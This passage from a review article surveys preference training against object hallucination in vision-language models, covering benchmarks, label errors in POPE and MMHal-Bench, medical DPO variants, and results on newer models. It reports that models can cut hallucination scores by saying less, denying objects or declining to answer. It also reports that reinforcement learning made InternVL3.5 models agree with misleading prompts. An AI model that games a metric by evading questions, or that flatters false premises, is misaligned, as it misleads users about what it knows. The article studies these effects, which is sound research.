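Most of the remaining cases were ties. The differences are probably too large to be due to chance, and the judges agree on the direction. But the judges chose the better answer overall, so a more informative answer could win without being more truthful. The study reports neither a hallucination rate nor results on AMBER, Object HalBench or MMHal-Bench. It labels the earlier model "base", which another table uses for the model before supervised fine-tuning. If the label means the same thing here, the gains combine the effects of both stages.

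Xu also gives examples where the trained model is more cautious than GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, but describes them as illustrations, not a benchmark. In one, only Xu's model declined to name an insect that was too indistinct to identify.

The study is therefore weak evidence about hallucination, and even weaker evidence about where answers should come from, because it has no version trained on sampled answers. Its design may not conflict with Yang and colleagues' view. Xu built many of the preference examples by expanding answers from the supervised stage, so the model had already learned to write something similar. OPA-DPO fine-tunes before DPO to achieve the same effect.

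### Separating sampling from the reward model

RLHF samples answers from the model being trained and scores them with a learned reward model. Most of its supposed advantage over training on a fixed dataset seems to come from the sampling, provided that something checks the answers accurately. RLAIF-V and SENTINEL greatly reduced hallucination using sampled answers without a separately trained reward model. LLaVA-RLHF used both, but its reinforcement learning stage did not lower the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench.

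Sampling answers from the model itself helps little unless they are checked well. When Yu and colleagues had the checker rate whole answers instead of single claims, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% for single claims. The model trained on the whole-answer ratings hallucinated in 53.1% of its descriptions, hardly better than with no training, compared with 20.6% for the model trained with claim-by-claim checking. SENTINEL's hallucination rate was 12.3% or 14.3% with a single detector and 6.6% with two.

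Poorly selected answers from the model can even be worse than good ones from outside. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* normally discards a prompt if all the sampled answers contain hallucinations or none do. The model hallucinated in 65% of its MMHal-Bench answers without this filter, 34% with it, and 48% when reference answers replaced the chosen ones.

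It is less clear whether sampling has to continue throughout training, as it does in PPO. SENTINEL and ViPSy get their results from answers that the starting model generated before preference training. RLAIF-V collects new answers only between rounds, and Apple's experiments with newly sampled pairs had mixed results. Continued sampling also takes more work, because each new batch of answers has to be judged.

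A learned reward can also be used to choose among answers after training. With DPO, an answer's log-ratio can serve as the reward. Yu and colleagues had their trained 7B model write 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest log-ratio per token. The model's hallucination rate fell from 10.5% to 6.8% on Object HalBench and from 44.5% to 39.7% on the human check. Dividing by length mattered because the unadjusted score favoured shorter answers. Scores from the 12B model also reduced hallucination in Qwen-VL-Chat, with no further training of that model.

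## What a lower hallucination score shows, and what it costs

A model can improve its score on most hallucination tests without getting better at reading images. It can describe less of the picture, answer "no" more often, or say that it can't tell. The tests also contain errors, and correcting them can change which model or method scores best.

### Shorter descriptions

Length matters most when a single false object makes a whole description count as hallucinated. Suppose 7% of the objects a model names are absent from the image, and errors are independent. A description that names ten objects then has a 52% chance of including at least one false object, while one that names five has a 30% chance. Naming fewer objects therefore lowers the response-level rate, even though the model is just as likely to be wrong about any given object.

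The share of mentioned objects that are absent stays at 7% in this example. In practice it can fall too, because invented objects cluster in the middle and later parts of a description. Suppose annotators list eight objects in a busier beach photograph: dog, beach, sea, sky, ball, towel, boat and umbrella. The model names, in this order, dog, beach, sea, sky, ball, child, towel and surfboard. AMBER's CHAIR and Cover depend on where it stops:

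| Last object named | Objects named | Absent objects | CHAIR | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfboard | 8 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| Child | 6 | 1 | 17% | 63% |
| Sky | 4 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

A model that learns only to stop after the sky gets a perfect CHAIR score and loses a third of its coverage.

Preference training can accidentally teach a model to say less. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2-VL-7B write both descriptions in each pair. For only one of the two, the model got a hint about which objects were present or absent. The chosen descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185, and training only on these pairs shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. When both descriptions came with hints, one correct and one false, the chosen descriptions averaged 106 tokens and the rejected ones 103. All three pair designs they tried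 reduced hallucination, so the lost detail would not have shown up in a hallucination score alone.

Amirloo and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of present objects that captions mention. They leave out CHAIR, which they found noisy and not always consistent with model quality. Seven of the methods described earlier also have coverage figures. Coverage fell with CHAIR-DPO, CHiP and OPA-DPO but rose with HALVA, DA-DPO, TARS and SCAPO, so a model can hallucinate less without mentioning fewer of the objects present. The published results for HD-DPO and SymMPO don't include coverage, which makes their low hallucination rates on descriptions harder to interpret.

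### False premises and the habit of saying no

Khayatan and colleagues were mainly interested in hallucinations that the wording of a question induces. Their test, HalluScope, asks four questions about each image. Three ask whether an object is there: one that is present, an unrelated one that is absent, and an absent one that would fit the scene. The fourth takes that last object for granted, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" when there is no cap. The table shows how often models answered the first three correctly and rejected the false premise in the fourth:

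| Model, before any further training | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |

InternVL3.5-8B, a 2025 model, is nearly perfect on objects that are present, yet it accepts most false premises.

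The proposed remedy, HalluVL-DPO, applies DPO to 20,000 pairs about computer-generated images. Some of the questions have false premises, and the chosen answers point this out. On HalluScope, the rate at which the models rejected false premises rose from 5.9% to 83.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 58.0% to 80.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

The gain looks smaller on CP-Bench, where half of the 1,500 questions have true premises:

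| Model | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5% | 100% | 50.3% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2% | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 63.4% | 75.3% | 69.3% |

Both models improved overall, but they now fail to acknowledge the object in about a quarter of the questions where it is present. Some of these answers may be refusals, since CP-Bench treats "I can't tell" as a denial. A model that declined every question would therefore be counted as rejecting every false premise. HalluScope also gives credit for vague answers, and it has no matching questions with true premises to show whether a model denies or evades those too.

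A smaller experiment suggests how the habit arises. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs whose answers differed sharply in meaning, then separately on 9,000 whose answers differed only moderately. The model trained on the sharp pairs rejected false premises more often (81% against 64%) but recognized present objects less often (75% against 88%). The researchers attribute this to more of the sharp pairs having a negative answer as the chosen one.

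POPEv2 tests the same tendency with altered photographs. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 500 images from MSCOCO's training set, which many vision-language models have been trained on. They covered one object in each image with a black patch and asked whether that object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no for 49.0% of the masked images. HA-DPO raised this only to 53.6% and POVID to 62.8%.

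Increasing the model's size did not help either. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the masked images fell from 94.2% with 2 billion parameters to 77.8% with 7 billion and 64.2% with 72 billion. But a black patch is an odd test, because a model might reasonably infer that the patch hides a laptop if the people in the picture seem to be using one.

The POPEv2 paper also reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states identified whether the object was visible in about 95% of cases or more, while the model's own answers were right in 81%. The model had evidently encoded the evidence but did not always use it. The paper's remedy, Obliviate, changes only the final layer, which turns internal states into words. It lowers the probability of phrases in which the model has invented objects, while ordinary supervised training on correct answers preserves the model's other abilities.

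Obliviate raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on masked images to 84.2%, but the published scores imply that its recognition of the same objects in the unmasked images fell from 95.4% to about 82%. Much of the gain therefore came from answering "no" more often. Average accuracy across the two sets still rose from 72% to 83%.

### Errors in the tests

When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B, most of their POPE scores stayed between 86% and 88% even as other scores improved. They reviewed 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that about 20 of the labels were incorrect or disputable, in one case because it was unclear whether a truck counts as a car.

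Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, then relabelled the whole test, with two people agreeing on each answer:

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The incorrect "yes" labels included a scooter listed as a motorcycle, while the incorrect "no" labels often involved objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass. Because most of the errors were in the "yes" labels, the original test favoured models that answer "yes" more readily. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth among 17 models, and InternVL2.5-78B, which answers "yes" less readily, rose from twelfth to second.

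Bad labels can account for most of a good model's remaining errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides how closely a model needs to inspect an image. Of the answers the system gave after a single look, 234 were wrong according to POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those are right and another 41 are excluded as ambiguous. The system stops after one look only when it rates the answer as reliable, so label errors probably account for a smaller share of the mistakes in its other answers.

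MMHal-Bench has a different defect, which is that its original judge, GPT-4, receives a reference answer and a list of objects but not the image. When Amirloo and colleagues compared two models on the benchmark, they disagreed with GPT-4's judgment in 21 of 96 cases. In one case, a model described four people as "a man, a woman, and two children". GPT-4 marked the extra detail as a hallucination because the reference answer gave only the number of people. In another case, GPT-4 failed to flag an invented side view of a backpack.

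One study replaced MMHal-Bench's text-only judge with GPT-4o, which sees the image, and kept the questions and instructions the same. This reversed the result of one of the study's own experiments. After DPO on a mixture of stored and newly sampled pairs, the model's rating fell from 2.95 to 2.83 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 with GPT-4o. Small differences on MMHal-Bench in papers that use the original judge therefore deserve little weight.

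### Nine DPO variants on medical images

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether DPO's gains carry over to medicine, where errors matter more. They trained two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, with nine variants of DPO that used false answers, degraded images or both. They also tested supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 instructions, a baseline that many hallucination papers omit.

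The tests covered questions about radiology and pathology images, captions for 164 medical images, and reports on 1,031 chest X-rays. For captions and reports, a language model split the expert's text into separate statements, then checked how many of them the answer covered or contradicted. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-Med:

| Training of LLaVA-Med | Questions answered correctly | Captions: covered | Captions: contradicted | Reports: covered | Reports: contradicted |
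|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 9.1% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.0% | 9.7% | 20.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| DPO with errors inserted by GPT-4o | 41.3% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| Image term with noisy images | 40.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| mDPO | 41.9% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 12.8% | 12.0% |

All nine variants improved question-answering accuracy, but most did no better than supervised fine-tuning. Three beat it on LLaVA-Med and four on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Only DPO with inserted errors beat it on both, by 0.3 and 1.3 points respectively.

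The results for written answers were inconsistent. Training with inserted errors made LLaVA-Med's captions more complete and less contradictory, but left its X-ray reports worse on both measures than before training. Adding the image term halved the contradictions in captions but made them cover less.

DPO did better in expert review. Two experts assessed how well four versions of LLaVA-Med had understood 40 captioned images and 40 X-rays. The untrained model severely misread 33 of the 40 captioned images, and the version with supervised fine-tuning misread 34. DPO with inserted errors reduced this to 20, and MMedPO, a variant designed for medical images, to 27. On the X-rays, DPO with inserted errors had 23 severe misreadings, against 31 for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore nearly match DPO on short questions and still do worse on longer answers. But after DPO,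 many of the severe errors had become minor ones rather than disappearing, and only 8 of the 40 captions had no misreadings.

### Transfer from one kind of error to another

Kim and colleagues next wrote pairs that targeted the errors the experts had found, such as confusing left with right or mistaking one type of scan for another. Accuracy on the medical questions rose to 45.5%, from 42.0% for the best of the nine variants. It was almost the same whether the pairs contrasted answers (45.5%), images (45.6%) or both (45.4%). Which errors the pairs targeted mattered more than the form of the loss, as in the comparisons on ordinary photographs.

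This also suggests that preference training mostly corrects what its pairs contain. Khayatan and colleagues tested this by removing one type of question at a time from their training data while keeping the total number of pairs the same. With one exception, each removal mainly lowered scores on tests with similar questions. Removing pairs in which the rejected answer gave a real object a false property, such as red and yellow lights instead of blue and white ones, lowered scores on every test, perhaps because the model can't learn from these pairs by simply denying that objects exist.

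Khayatan and colleagues rebuilt the dataset for Antidote, an earlier recipe, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on it. Half of the dataset's pairs concern questions with true or false premises. The model's rejection of false premises rose from 5.9% to 81.8%, but its accuracy on direct questions about objects that were plausible but absent fell from 58.5% to 53.9%. A model can therefore learn to object to "What colour is the chair?" when a picture has no chair, and still answer yes to "Is there a chair?" about the same picture.

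### Do the gains hold on newer models?

Most of the large reductions in hallucination were on LLaVA-1.5, which had many errors to correct. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same way on 8,000 examples. They tested DPO, mDPO, CHiP and their own method, OPPO, which extends mDPO's image term to three versions of each image: one that enlarges the region the model attends to, the original, and a noisy copy. OPPO trains the policy to give the true answer a higher probability when the image is clearer.

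| Training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination: LLaVA-1.5 | AMBER: Qwen2.5-VL | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination: LLaVA-1.5 | MMHal-Bench: Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 21.1% | 59.2% | 27.5% |
| DPO | 34.5% | 20.5% | 65.8% | 27.0% |
| mDPO | 24.5% | 20.8% | 65.2% | 27.2% |
| CHiP | 19.9% | 20.3% | 56.2% | 26.5% |
| OPPO | 14.9% | 19.2% | 52.0% | 25.4% |

On AMBER, OPPO removed 63% of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated descriptions but only 9% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Coverage rose from 50.1% to 59.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.6% to 55.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, so neither model hallucinated less by naming fewer objects. After OPPO, the older LLaVA-1.5 did better than Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER, but it still hallucinated twice as often on MMHal-Bench, which has more varied questions.

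The small gains on Qwen2.5-VL may be partly due to the data. Many of the pairs came from RLAIF-V's dataset, which contains other models' answers and so their mistakes. SENTINEL, which built pairs from the model's own sentences, greatly reduced Qwen2.5-VL's hallucinations, and HII-DPO also helped. So preference training can still help a newer model, but reusing pairs made for an older one seems to achieve little.

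Preference-based fine-tuning can also damage skills that general tests miss. On KIE-HVQA, a demanding test of reading text in images, all four methods lowered accuracy from 43.5% to between 27.8% and 31.6%, while the average over three general benchmarks changed by less than half a point. Zou and colleagues suspect that the trained models became worse at following KIE-HVQA's long instructions.

InternVL's developers have made preference training a standard step in training their models. They use MPO, the three-part loss that includes DPO, but it doesn't seem to reduce hallucination. On Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to 13.9% of questions about absent objects before MPO and 20.6% after it. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 13.1% to 14.4%.

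Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured InternVL3.5 after each stage of its training. Their test, UniHall, has 2,170 questions about objects, misleading instructions and factual knowledge:

| InternVL3.5 | Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After MPO | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | All questions | 41.1% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
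| 8B | Going along with a misleading prompt | 26.5% | 28.0% | 36.5% |
| 14B | All questions | 40.3% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| 14B | Going along with a misleading prompt | 30.5% | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| 38B | All questions | 37.5% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 38B | Going along with a misleading prompt | 24.5% | 27.5% | 33.5% |

MPO left the overall hallucination rate almost unchanged. The reinforcement learning that followed made these three models more likely to go along with a false suggestion, which the researchers attribute to rewards for being helpful. The 30B model was an exception, with the same rate on misleading prompts (22.0%) after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning.

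The overall measure agreed with human judgements in only 74% of cases, so small changes in it mean little. It also penalises long answers. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 32.2% of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 27.7%. But when the researchers checked answers claim by claim, they found that Gemini models were not substantially more prone to making things up than GPT models. The measure can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on how long its answers are.
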